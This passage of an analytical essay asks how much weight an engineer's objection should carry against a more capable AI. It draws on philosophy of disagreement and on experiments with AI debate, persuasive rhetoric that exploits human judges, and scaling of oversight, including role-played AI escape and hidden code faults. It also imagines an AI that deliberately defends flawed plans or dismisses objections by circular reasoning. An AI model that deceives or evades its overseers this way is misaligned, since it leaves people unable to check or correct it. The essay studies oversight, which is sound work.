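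Cowen and Hanson think most lasting disagreements come from *self-favouring priors*. People start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, and then discount whoever disagrees. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break standards they hold others to, not that they lie. Their case rests largely on everyday observation, and they don't measure how many disputes start this way. Aaronson doubts that rational people must share a prior, because he thinks having different priors is part of what makes them different people.

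An AI can believe that it reasons better than the engineer without being biased in its own favour. Cowen and Hanson give the example of two witnesses to a speeding car, one with perfect eyesight and the other nearsighted. Both should give more weight to the account of the witness who sees better. Similarly, if the AI has a long record of better forecasts, the engineer should give more weight to the AI's forecasts.

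But if she really has allowed for being the weaker reasoner and still objects, the AI can't discount her again for the same reason. Cowen and Hanson conclude that the important difference between two people who disagree is often which of them is more likely to be deceiving themselves, and that intelligence matters mainly as a clue to this. They list other possible clues, such as self-interest and being unable to give supporting arguments, but warn that people choose whichever clues count against their opponents. An AI could easily do this to an engineer who objects but can't say where the argument goes wrong.

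### Grounds from outside the dispute

The engineer disputes that the AI's argument is sound, so the AI would be assuming the point at issue if it reasoned that the argument is sound, that anyone who understood a sound argument would accept it, and that she therefore hasn't understood. An AI with a flawed argument could reason the same way, and if it always did, it could never learn of a mistake from an objection.

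David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, proposed a principle called *Independence*, under which someone deciding how far to trust an opponent's belief must set aside the reasoning behind their own. *From Independence to Conciliationism* describes the kind of dismissal this is meant to prevent, in which a person says that since *p* is true, anyone who denies it is wrong, however reliable she usually is. Philosophers call views *steadfast* if they generally let people keep their confidence when others disagree, and *conciliatory* if they often require people to revise it. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen traces this split to how each side thinks people should judge the credentials of those who disagree with them.

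The AI can still conclude that the engineer has misunderstood if it has independent evidence, such as a failed test of understanding on the step she disputes, or her record on past objections. If 45 of her last 50 objections that survived explanation turned out to be misreadings, the AI can start from a 90% chance that this one is too. But someone else, such as an independent hydrologist, must have judged those 50 cases. If the AI counted 45 as misreadings because it disagreed with them, the record adds no evidence beyond the AI's own opinion.

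Suppose two people have equally good records, and one of them assumes in each new disagreement that the other made the mistake. After a hundred disagreements, he could conclude that he is much the better judge, although nobody has checked any of the answers. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that building up a record this way is absurd. An AI that counts every objection as a misunderstanding would become steadily more confident in itself for the same bad reason.

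Philosophers have had trouble stating Independence precisely. Suppose the engineer said the reservoir would rise by a kilometre overnight. The AI could surely dismiss this, but it would be relying on what it knows about rainfall and reservoirs, which it also used to make its own forecast. If it had to set that knowledge aside, it would have little left to judge her by. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives several counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version. The basic complaint about circular dismissals seems right, even though the exact rule is disputed.

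### The reply from right reasons

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended the opposite position, usually called the *right reasons* view. If the AI has weighed the evidence correctly, the evidence still supports its conclusion even if the engineer misreads it. Asking the AI to become less confident would penalize it for her mistake. Weatherson makes a related complaint about giving a friend's opinion equal weight. He has already considered his friend's reasons and found them inadequate; otherwise he would have agreed with his friend.

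Weatherson's complaint has some force when both sides have stated all their reasons. It has less when the engineer can't put into words what she learned in twenty years at the dam, because the AI hasn't weighed reasons she never gave it.

The right reasons view permits an AI to stand firm if its argument is sound but not if the argument is subtly flawed, though the AI may be equally sure of its reasoning in both cases. It also permits the engineer to stand firm against a far better reasoner if she is right. This may be a correct account of what the evidence supports, but the director would have to know who is right before he could apply it, so it can't help him decide whom to believe.

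Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, discusses the idea that disagreement can require people to revise their beliefs even when they had assessed the evidence correctly. An AI that knows it sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to revise its beliefs, because it can't rule out that it has made one this time. If it is known to be the better reasoner, the revision may be small. Suppose the AI's honest schedules fail one time in two hundred. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 raises its estimate of a flaw from 0.5% to 1.4%, and one with a ratio of 15 raises it to 7%.

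Independence therefore doesn't require a far more capable AI to move its estimate halfway towards the engineer's. In many cases the two views would give almost the same estimate. They differ more when the engineer has a good record on the point in dispute. An AI that relies on its own reasoning might then stay at 0.5% when it should report 7%, and that difference could matter a great deal to the towns below the dam.

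### Advisers as instruments

One way to give the engineer's objection less weight without dismissing it is to treat her as a measuring instrument. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two people whose thermometers have been equally reliable. One now reads 68 degrees and the other 72. Neither person has good reason to favour his own thermometer just because it is his.

Elga applies this idea to all advisers, whether they are better, worse or equal reasoners. Before working through a problem, a person estimates how likely an adviser is to be right if the two of them end up disagreeing. That estimate sets the weight of the adviser's opinion, and the person may not lower it later merely because the adviser disagreed. If the adviser is equally able, her conclusion gets the same weight as the person's own.

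Suppose the AI and the engineer each judge which of two schedules will store more water. The AI picks the right one 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the engineer's. The table shows how much her opinion should change the director's confidence in the AI.

| How often the engineer is right | Chance the AI is right if she disagrees | Chance the AI is right if she agrees |
|---|---|---|
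| 90% | 68% | 99% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 98% | 89% |

An engineer who is right 70% of the time is far less reliable than the AI, but her disagreement still more than doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, from 5% to 11%. An adviser's disagreement gives no information only if she is right exactly half the time. In the bottom row, the engineer is wrong more often than she is right, so her disagreement makes it slightly more likely that the AI is correct.

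These figures require a record for the right kind of question, since the engineer may be much more reliable about gates than about storm statistics. If she and the AI both rely on the same faulty river gauge, their mistakes are no longer unrelated, and her agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Unlike a thermometer, she can also be asked for her reason. If she can give one, the director should look into it before he relies on her average.

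### Whether the objector should give way

The engineer also has to decide what to believe. Elga uses the word *guru* for an adviser you defer to completely. Deferring to a guru roughly means believing what the guru would believe if they also had your extra evidence. An engineer who treats the AI as a guru would ask what it would conclude if it knew how gate three behaves in a frost. She can accept its judgement about everything else and still reject the schedule, because the AI reached its conclusion without that fact.

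The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Under her *Preemption Thesis*, someone who realises that an authority believes something should adopt the belief. The fact that the authority holds it should replace all of that person's earlier reasons on the question, not just be added to them.

A calculation shows why this is attractive. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the engineer 70%, they disagree on 32% of questions. If she trusts her own judgement in a tenth of those disagreements, chosen at random, she is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 95% if she always copies the AI.

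The 2015 paper calls this a Hobbesian approach to authority, after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted citizens to submit to a sovereign, and argues that it gives problematic results. Dormandy argues that someone who properly combines an authority's opinion with her own reasons can reach the truth at least as often, and sometimes more often. In the same calculation, suppose a tenth of the disagreements are about the gates, and the engineer is right in 60% of those. If she trusts herself only there, she is right 95.6% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. The gain depends on her recognising the cases where she knows better. If the capability gap also makes her worse at recognising them, Zagzebski's rule is safer.

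Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, doesn't ask for blind obedience either. She holds that our only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything in our minds, now and in the future. She discusses her critics' example of a father who can't believe that his son died in a war, despite strong evidence. He could make his beliefs consistent by giving up whatever conflicts with the belief that his son is alive. Zagzebski agrees that such a conflict can be resolved in more than one way and says that a person should look for the most conscientious one. An engineer who rejected each new page because it supported the schedule could be like the father, so it isn't enough that her objection survives.

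Whichever rule the engineer uses to form her beliefs, the director loses information if she tells him only the conclusion she reached by it. If she adopts the AI's conclusion because the AI holds it and then reports that she agrees, he may think he has two independent opinions when he has one. She can avoid this by telling him both that she trusts the AI's conclusion and that she would have rejected the schedule on her own.

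Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defends people who refuse to be argued out of a belief. His essay on *epistemic learned helplessness*, first posted in 2013, begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone given a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. After his experience with the rival cranks, Alexander thought it sensible not to act on arguments that convinced him in a field he didn't know. On this view, the engineer can reasonably keep an objection that she can no longer support.

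Such a policy protects her, but it also makes her persistence less informative to others. Suppose she starts with the survival rates from the earlier example of an AI with bad aims, shown in the middle column below. She then decides never to give way on any schedule that uses a certain part of the flood space. Suppose 40% of each kind of schedule uses that part, and her habits on the others stay the same.

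| Kind of schedule | She holds out without the policy | She holds out with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed through honest error | 56% | 74% |
| Flawed and deliberately defended | 5% | 43% |
| Sound | 20% | 52% |

The policy makes her much harder to manipulate. She now resists more than eight times as many of the deliberately defended schedules, but she also opposes more than half of the sound ones. For honest errors, the likelihood ratio of her objection falls from 2.8 to 1.4. She can undo much of the damage by telling the director when she is following the policy. Her persistence in those cases is not evidence about the schedule, but her other objections still have a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

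The AI has no grounds for calling this a misunderstanding. She may have understood every page and decided in advance that understanding it would not be enough. More explanation won't help her, but the AI could offer a schedule that doesn't use that part of the flood space.

### When the two sides start from different commitments

The engineer and the AI may also have started with beliefs too far apart for explanation to bring them together. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the climate has changed enough to make the old storm records misleading, and the AI thinks there is a 1% chance. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the climate has changed that much than if it has not. She moves to 91% and the AI to 9%. Both have updated correctly, but they are further apart than before. Three more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring both to at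 least 99%, so the difference can disappear as evidence accumulates.

The dispute will last longer if the engineer and the AI disagree about what counts as evidence. The engineer might think that statistical models are useless for floods larger than any on record, while the AI considers them the best guide available. Each new simulation would then make the AI more confident in its case without persuading her.

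Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot resolve some disputes, because people can argue productively only if they share enough background beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a *deep disagreement*, they don't. Wright separates this modest claim from Fogelin's more radical one, that such disputes cannot be resolved rationally by any means. The modest claim could be true without the radical one. The engineer might come to trust the models after running the reservoir with them for ten winters, and that would be a rational change of mind even if no argument had produced it. Lugg replied in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986) that there was no cause for alarm.

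An AI could misuse the idea of deep disagreement much as it could misuse the idea of misunderstanding. If it decides that the engineer's starting point means no argument could persuade her, it no longer has to answer her. It needs grounds from outside the dispute for that decision too. For example, it could show that she also rejects the same kind of model when the model favours keeping more flood space, which would suggest that she objects to the method and not just to the result.

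If the disagreement turns out to be deep, the director would probably have objected whether the schedule was sound or flawed, so her persistence is little evidence of a mistake in the forty pages. But it shows that the schedule depends on a commitment the AI hasn't justified to her, such as trusting models about floods nobody has seen. The AI's skill at working out what follows from that commitment doesn't give her a reason to share it.

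## What experiments show about weaker judges who hold out

The hit rates and false-alarm rates in the dam case so far have been made up. Measuring real ones requires a weaker judge, a speaker who argues for an answer, and questions whose answers the researchers already know. Six recent studies come close to this setup. They report accuracy and rejection rates, so the likelihood ratios below are new calculations from those figures. Most of the ratios fall between 1 and 3.

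### Keeping an answer after hearing the other side

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them. Some then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements. Others consulted a single copy, which had to defend the statement it was assigned. Both groups then chose again.

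People who started with the true statement had a sound doubt about the false one, and the share who kept that doubt serves as the hit rate. People who started with the false statement had a baseless doubt about the true one, and the share who kept that doubt serves as the false-alarm rate. The researchers also tested AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Judge and set-up | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Likelihood ratio |
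|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 34 of 38 | 35 of 54 | 1.4 |
| People, consultancy | 23 of 41 | 23 of 39 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 145 of 162 | 23 of 28 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 140 of 162 | 23 of 30 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 160 of 171 | 19 of 27 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 166 of 168 | 17 of 30 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 184 of 184 | 8 of 14 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 169 of 180 | 6 of 16 | 2.5 |

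After a debate, people who held out were somewhat more likely to be right than before, but only about half of them were right. Changing sides was better evidence, since 19 of the 23 people who did so moved to the true statement. Two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their ratios were 1.4 and 1.1. Pooling all 324 people gives a ratio of 1.3, with a margin of error from about 1.1 to 1.5.

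After a consultancy, 18 people gave up a right answer and 16 gave up a wrong one, so holding out was not evidence that a person was right or wrong. With only 80 people, the margin of error runs from about 0.65 to 1.4, and the difference from the debate results could be due to chance.

A judge who keeps an answer isn't always objecting to the speaker. In a debate, one of the two speakers always agrees with the judge. In a consultancy, the consultant sometimes defended the statement the judge had already chosen, and the counts don't separate these judges from the ones the consultant contradicted. The engineer at the dam is always contradicted, so 0.95 is only a rough guide to her case.

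The capability gap in this study was a gap in knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more about the technologies than the people did, and the researchers asked the people not to look anything up. But the questions needed no long reasoning, and anyone who knew the facts could have answered them. The study therefore provides little evidence about arguments that are too difficult for a listener to follow.

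The AI judges started with 84% to 93% of their answers right, so each of their ratios is based on 14 to 30 wrong answers. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one judge in the table, GPT-5.2. Smaller models did worse. The accuracy of Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, fell from 72% to 48%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so the order of the arguments often affected whether it kept or gave up an answer.

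Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters but can still evaluate them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma 3 too far below them. Human judges don't fit this explanation well, because they benefited even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest.

### Confidence and company

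A director might pay more attention to an engineer who is very sure, and after a debate this would have helped. People who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Those who were right were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be this confident as those who were wrong. There is less reason to trust confidence in the consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%.

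In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that people's confidence was not a useful sign that they were right, even after debate. They had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. People who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In most of these debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, and more confident people were slightly more likely to choose that side. Confidence may partly measure how well someone has been persuaded, so the director would need the engineer's own record to know how much weight to give the engineer's confidence.

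Several objectors can be more useful than one, provided they stay independent. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the final figure to 65%. Letting people talk in a chat room for a few minutes left accuracy at about 62% but raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

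The same study measured what happens to a lone objector among AI judges. The researchers told each judge to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic, then let panels discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. Right minority answers therefore survived discussion 0.9 times as often as wrong ones, which made a surviving minority view slightly less likely to be right than before. In panels of different models, the ratio was 1.1. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only in panels of seven, where the ratios were 0.9 and 1.2.

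These judges were roughly equals, so the experiment concerns pressure from a majority rather than from a better reasoner. Still, if the director has the engineer meet with three AI reviewers, he should probably get her verdict beforehand.

### What a fluent explanation removes

In the picture test by Cai and colleagues, plain explanations made rejections rarer but raised their likelihood ratio to 2.4. In the model where explanation wears objections away, these figures imply a net loss of about 30% of the sound objections (*a*) and 46% of the baseless ones (*b*).

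These averages cover very different judges. GPT-5.4 mini wrote every answer and explanation. On its own, it answered 52.2% of the questions correctly, and five of the 14 judges did better.

| Judges, by their own accuracy on the questions | Number | Likelihood ratio of a rejection after a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the explainer's | 5 | 3.3 to 6.3 |
| The explainer's own model | 1 | 2.8 |
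| Lower than the explainer's | 8 | 1.1 to 2.7 |

Every judge that was better than the explainer at the task gave more informative rejections than every judge that was worse. The least informative rejections came from two small models, which rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones. Some of these ratios depend on only four or five mistaken rejections, so their exact order means little. The pattern still fits the worry that a capability gap makes judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The overall ratio of 2.4 is also too high for most judges weaker than the explainer.

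Explanations removed firm objections as well as hesitant ones. When given a plausible explanation, a judge accepted 36–39% of the answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With generic filler text instead, it accepted 10%. Deliberate persuasion worked no better on average than a plain justification. The 41 persuasion techniques tested, including threats and dense lists of facts, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for a plain justification.

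The judges saw each version of an answer separately. They never had to object, hear a reply and then decide whether to keep the objection, so the study measures how explanation affects rejection rather than how a dispute develops. An engineer who has put her doubt in writing may be less likely to change her mind, for good or bad reasons.

Liu and colleagues tested how rhetoric affects people's judgment, using debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and participants had to decide who was guilty without reading the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used padding, professional-sounding jargon, faulty reasoning or repeated appeals to its opening facts. This moved people's choices towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

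The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Assuming both kinds of debate had equal numbers of readers, people rejected the rewritten side about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 40% when it was right, a ratio of about 1.1. Speaking order mattered more than the rewriting. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

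About 30% of people identified which side was using the rhetoric. They agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for others, but they were no more accurate. Some of the arguments they resisted were correct. An engineer who rejects the forty pages because they sound like a sales pitch could likewise be rejecting a good schedule, since an AI can write a sales pitch for a good schedule too.

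Any capability gap in this study was mostly a gap in information. Ordinary readers can solve these puzzles, but participants saw only the facts the debaters chose to present. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than in an ordinary debate.

### Reasons and kinds of flaw

If the director asks the engineer for her reason, he will want to know whether some kinds of reason deserve more weight. In the detective study, 242 people explained their choice in writing. All nine who pointed to a contradiction in someone's story chose the right culprit, but they had all read the easiest mystery, which 72% of people got right. Nine people with a 72% chance each would all be right about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence at best that pointing to a contradiction deserves more weight than other reasons.

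How closely citing physical evidence was linked to being right depended on the case. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, and citing it had a ratio of 2.9 in favour of being right. The ratio was 3.0 in the story of a stolen necklace, where heel marks were an important clue. In the easiest story it was 0.7, so people who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the others. The researchers found no kind of reasoning that protected people from the rewritten arguments, so it seems unwise to trust an objection just because it uses a respectable kind of reasoning.

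Judges also notice some flaws far more readily than others. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took worked solutions to school mathematics problems and either deleted a required step, added an invented fact or left them intact. AI judges then said whether the answer followed. The table compares the largest judge, which had 26 billion parameters, with a much smaller one from the same family.

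| Judge | Flagged intact solutions | Flagged a deleted step | Flagged an invented fact | Ratio for a deleted step | Ratio for an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Gemma 4, E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 6.6 | 6.4 |

An objection from the larger judge would be strong evidence of a flaw if most flaws were invented facts, but weak evidence if most were missing steps. If half the flawed solutions contain each kind of flaw, the judge's overall ratio is 8.5. If nine in ten have a missing step instead, the ratio is 3.6, although the judge hasn't changed. At the dam, the engineer's record with one kind of schedule may therefore mislead a director who is considering another kind.

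The lack of an objection is also stronger evidence against some flaws than others. When the judge accepts a solution, the odds that it contains an invented fact fall by more than a quarter, but the odds that a step has been deleted fall by only about 3%.

The larger judge objected to only three of the 150 intact solutions, so its ratios are very uncertain. The ratio for invented facts could plausibly be from 5 to 46, and the one for deleted steps could be below 1. Madiraju adds the more basic caveat that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. If a judge could work out the missing step, passing the solution was defensible, so many of the apparent misses may not be errors.

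A second experiment in the study suggests one way an objection can disappear without being answered. A problem gave no prices, but the question asked for a total in dollars. When the question added only that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question said that he sold each item for $3, the model used that price to calculate a total, although nothing in the original problem supported it. Across four models, responses flagged a gap 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the question included a usable but unsupported premise.

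Accepting a number from the person who asks is often reasonable, and nobody had told these models to reject such premises. But the engineer might also accept a plausible inflow figure that the AI supplies to fill a gap in its argument. Because she had objected that something was missing, the figure would appear to answer her objection.

Neither experiment included a stronger reasoner or any replies to objections. The results show how the value of an objection can vary with the flaw, but not how it varies with the capability gap.

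### When somebody checks the objection

The director can investigate objections as well as count them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how weaker judges use an objection. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so its disagreement could be evidence of an error.

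The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions, and compared the scores with those from a consultancy without a critic. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. With simpler instructions, one of the three gains shrank to about 7 points.

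Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what they said. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairs, the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. One judge's checking rate fell from 82% after a full consultancy to 31% after a full debate. It tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony, much as a judge in the Disagreement Resolution experiment accepted whatever the consultants agreed on.

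Neither condition held in the unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell from five pairs which condition matters more. The practical lesson is still plausible. If the engineer says that page 20 uses the wrong spillway figure, the director learns more by looking up the figure than by noting that an experienced engineer disagrees.

In one successful pair, the critic's opening statement raised the judge's rejection of incorrect solutions by 35 percentage points and lowered its rejection of correct ones by about 2. Both changes raise the likelihood ratio of a rejection, although they alone don't determine its size. When critics made mistakes, they mostly approved bad solutions and seldom invented faults in good ones, which also makes their objections more informative.

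Rebuttals had almost no effect on verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. An objection that had survived a rebuttal was therefore about as good evidence of a flaw as one that had never faced a reply. In the wearing-away model, *a* and *b* are both close to zero here. If a rebuttal removed 3% of sound objections and 6% of baseless ones, the ratio of sound to baseless objections would rise by a factor of only 1.03. The experiment tested a single exchange between equally strong speakers on problems that the judge could see, so a tenth reply from a much stronger explainer might have a different effect.

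The capability gap between speaker and judge was wide on the puzzles. The stronger models solved just over 60% of them, while the two judges solved 12.5% and 29%. Both pairs benefited from the critic, perhaps because checking a proposed solution to a puzzle is much easier than finding one. On the programming problems, the gaps were only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Unlike these critics, the engineer is weaker than the explainer she opposes. But the study's first condition compares the critic with the judge, so she could help the director if she is better than he is at spotting bad schedules, even if the AI is better than both of them. This is a guess, because the experiments never tested a critic weaker than the model it criticised. Critics did help a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as strong as the speakers, the critic's benefit fell from 14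 points to about 3, because the new judge caught most of the errors alone.

### As the gap widens

An objector's record may go out of date as the explainer improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer's rating in a game is *D* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

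*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

This gives 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% at a difference of 200 points and 9% at 400.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer. In debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. The other two games are a search for a hidden fault in computer code and a role-played escape by an AI. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, then compared both ratings with its general ability on a public leaderboard.

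A gap in general ability does not translate directly into a gap in skill at a particular game. In the researchers' model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to understand it, then rises with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing more to learn. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any harder to judge. In the code game, the opponents gained more from general ability than the overseers did, because stronger opponents were more likely to write a program that worked and contained the fault they intended, not because they were better at hiding faults.

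From the fitted curves, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimates fall further when the system at the top is stronger.

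Debate's 51.7% is well above the figures for the other three games, but a judge who chose a side by coin toss would win half the time. If the 51.7% came from a single debate, and the judge made both kinds of mistake equally often, the likelihood ratio of a rejection would be only 1.07. The low figures for the other games are not directly comparable, because an overseer who guessed would not win half of those.

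The study tests a capability gap more directly than the others, but its setup is less like a real dispute. All the players were language models, the leaderboard partly measures what users like, and another AI decided who had won the role-played escapes. Nobody raised an objection and kept to it after hearing an explanation. The curves also describe models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist.

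Given the general pattern, the director still has reason to remeasure the engineer's hit rate and false-alarm rate whenever he installs a more capable AI. He should worry most about her objections to the storm statistics, where the gap between her and the AI will probably have widened, and least about objections that rest on facts only she has.

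## Disputes later settled by an independent check

The researchers in those experiments knew the right answers before anyone objected. In ordinary disputes somebody has to find the answer, and people who can't agree about an explanation sometimes settle the dispute without having to follow the explanation. They play the game a hundred times, construct a counterexample, check the proof with a program or call in a second team of doctors.

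| Dispute | Who objected | Did they name a faulty step? | How long the objection lasted | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Monty Hall puzzle | Thousands of magazine readers, wrongly | Yes | Months, or longer for some | Playing the game many times |
| A theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky | Carlos Simpson, rightly | No | 15 years | His counterexample, once Voevodsky accepted it |
| Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture | Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix | Yes | From 2018 onwards | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
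| The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis | People wary of a proof nobody had read | No | About a day | Programs that check proofs |
| Hospital care under Martha's Rule | Families, patients and staff, sometimes rightly | Sometimes | Until a second team came | A review by other clinicians |

### Thousands of objections to a correct answer

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine Parade, discussed a puzzle based on a television game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door instead. Vos Savant said that the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three. The first pick is right one time in three, and switching then loses. Otherwise the contestant has picked a goat and the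 host has shown the other one, so the remaining door hides the car.

About 10,000 readers, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, wrote to *Parade* about Marilyn vos Savant's answer to the Monty Hall problem, and most said she was wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Monty Hall problem*. By her own count, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities opposed her answer. Most critics identified the step they rejected, arguing that with two doors left, each must have an even chance. She replied in further columns, but the objection survived. Scientific American's *Let's make a deal* recounts that many professional mathematicians repeatedly failed to grasp the solution after seeing it.

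The two sides would have disagreed about who was the weaker reasoner. Vos Savant was famous for a record IQ score, but many of the professors thought they were correcting an amateur.

Her answer was right, so the objections were false alarms. The 92% and 65% don't reliably measure the false-alarm rate among readers, because Parade reached tens of millions of people and those who agree with a column seldom write to say so. The letters also provide no hit rate, because nobody knows how many people would have written if she had got the puzzle wrong.

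In February 1991, vos Savant suggested that school classes play the Monty Hall game and count the wins. Suppose a class switches doors in 120 games and wins 80 of them. That result is about 900 times as likely if switching wins two thirds of the time as if it wins half the time. A reader who was 95% sure that vos Savant was wrong should then be about 98% sure that she was right. He can reach that conclusion from an honest record of the games, without relying on her explanation.

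The classes got the result she predicted, and Abakcus, a mathematics blog, reports that more of her readers came to agree with her over the next two years. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians in history, did not accept her answer until somebody showed him a computer simulation. Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate* recounts that Robert Sachs, a mathematician who had been among her harshest critics, wrote to apologise. Some people still rejected the answer after explanations, simulations and formal proofs.

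Some readers reasonably objected that vos Savant's first column didn't make the host's rules clear, and the simulation couldn't settle this. She had assumed that the host always opens a losing door and always offers the switch. For *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, Tierney (1991) took the puzzle to Monty Hall, who had hosted the show. Hall pointed out that a host who can choose whether to offer the switch may offer it only to contestants who have already picked the car, in which case switching always loses. Playing the game by vos Savant's rules can't show whether those were the rules intended in the question.

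### A correct objection that named no step

Around 1990 the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem in homotopy theory, which studies the features of a space that stretching or bending does not change. According to the theorem, a fairly simple kind of algebraic structure can capture those features for every space. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that the theorem was false because such structures cannot capture those features for an ordinary sphere.

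Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't find the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof. They had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He later gave two reasons for the delay. Because Simpson had not located the error, it was unclear whether the theorem or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations, so other mathematicians quietly stopped using the result instead of challenging them. The Voevodsky page in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* now has a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

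Voevodsky's first reason explains why he had doubts better than it explains why the dispute took fifteen years to settle. Suppose the published proof had a 5% chance of containing a fatal error and the counterexample, independently, had a 10% chance. Because they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, which raises the chance that the proof is wrong from 5% to 34%. If other people check the counterexample and reduce its chance of error to 1%, the chance that the proof is wrong rises to 84%. They can get that far without finding the faulty step in the proof, because they only need to check the counterexample, which is usually shorter than the argument it contradicts.

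The authors' earlier discussion probably did more harm than good. They had rejected a similar criticism, so Simpson's paper seemed to raise a point they had already answered. But both had a stake in the theorem, and each had only the other to confirm that the criticism failed.

In 2000, while lecturing on a paper he had written in 1992–93, Voevodsky found another error that readers had missed. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper closely without noticing it. He proved a weaker result that was enough for his main conclusions. These episodes helped persuade him that mathematicians should have computers check their proofs, and he spent much of his later career on making that practical.

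### A named step and a charge of misunderstanding

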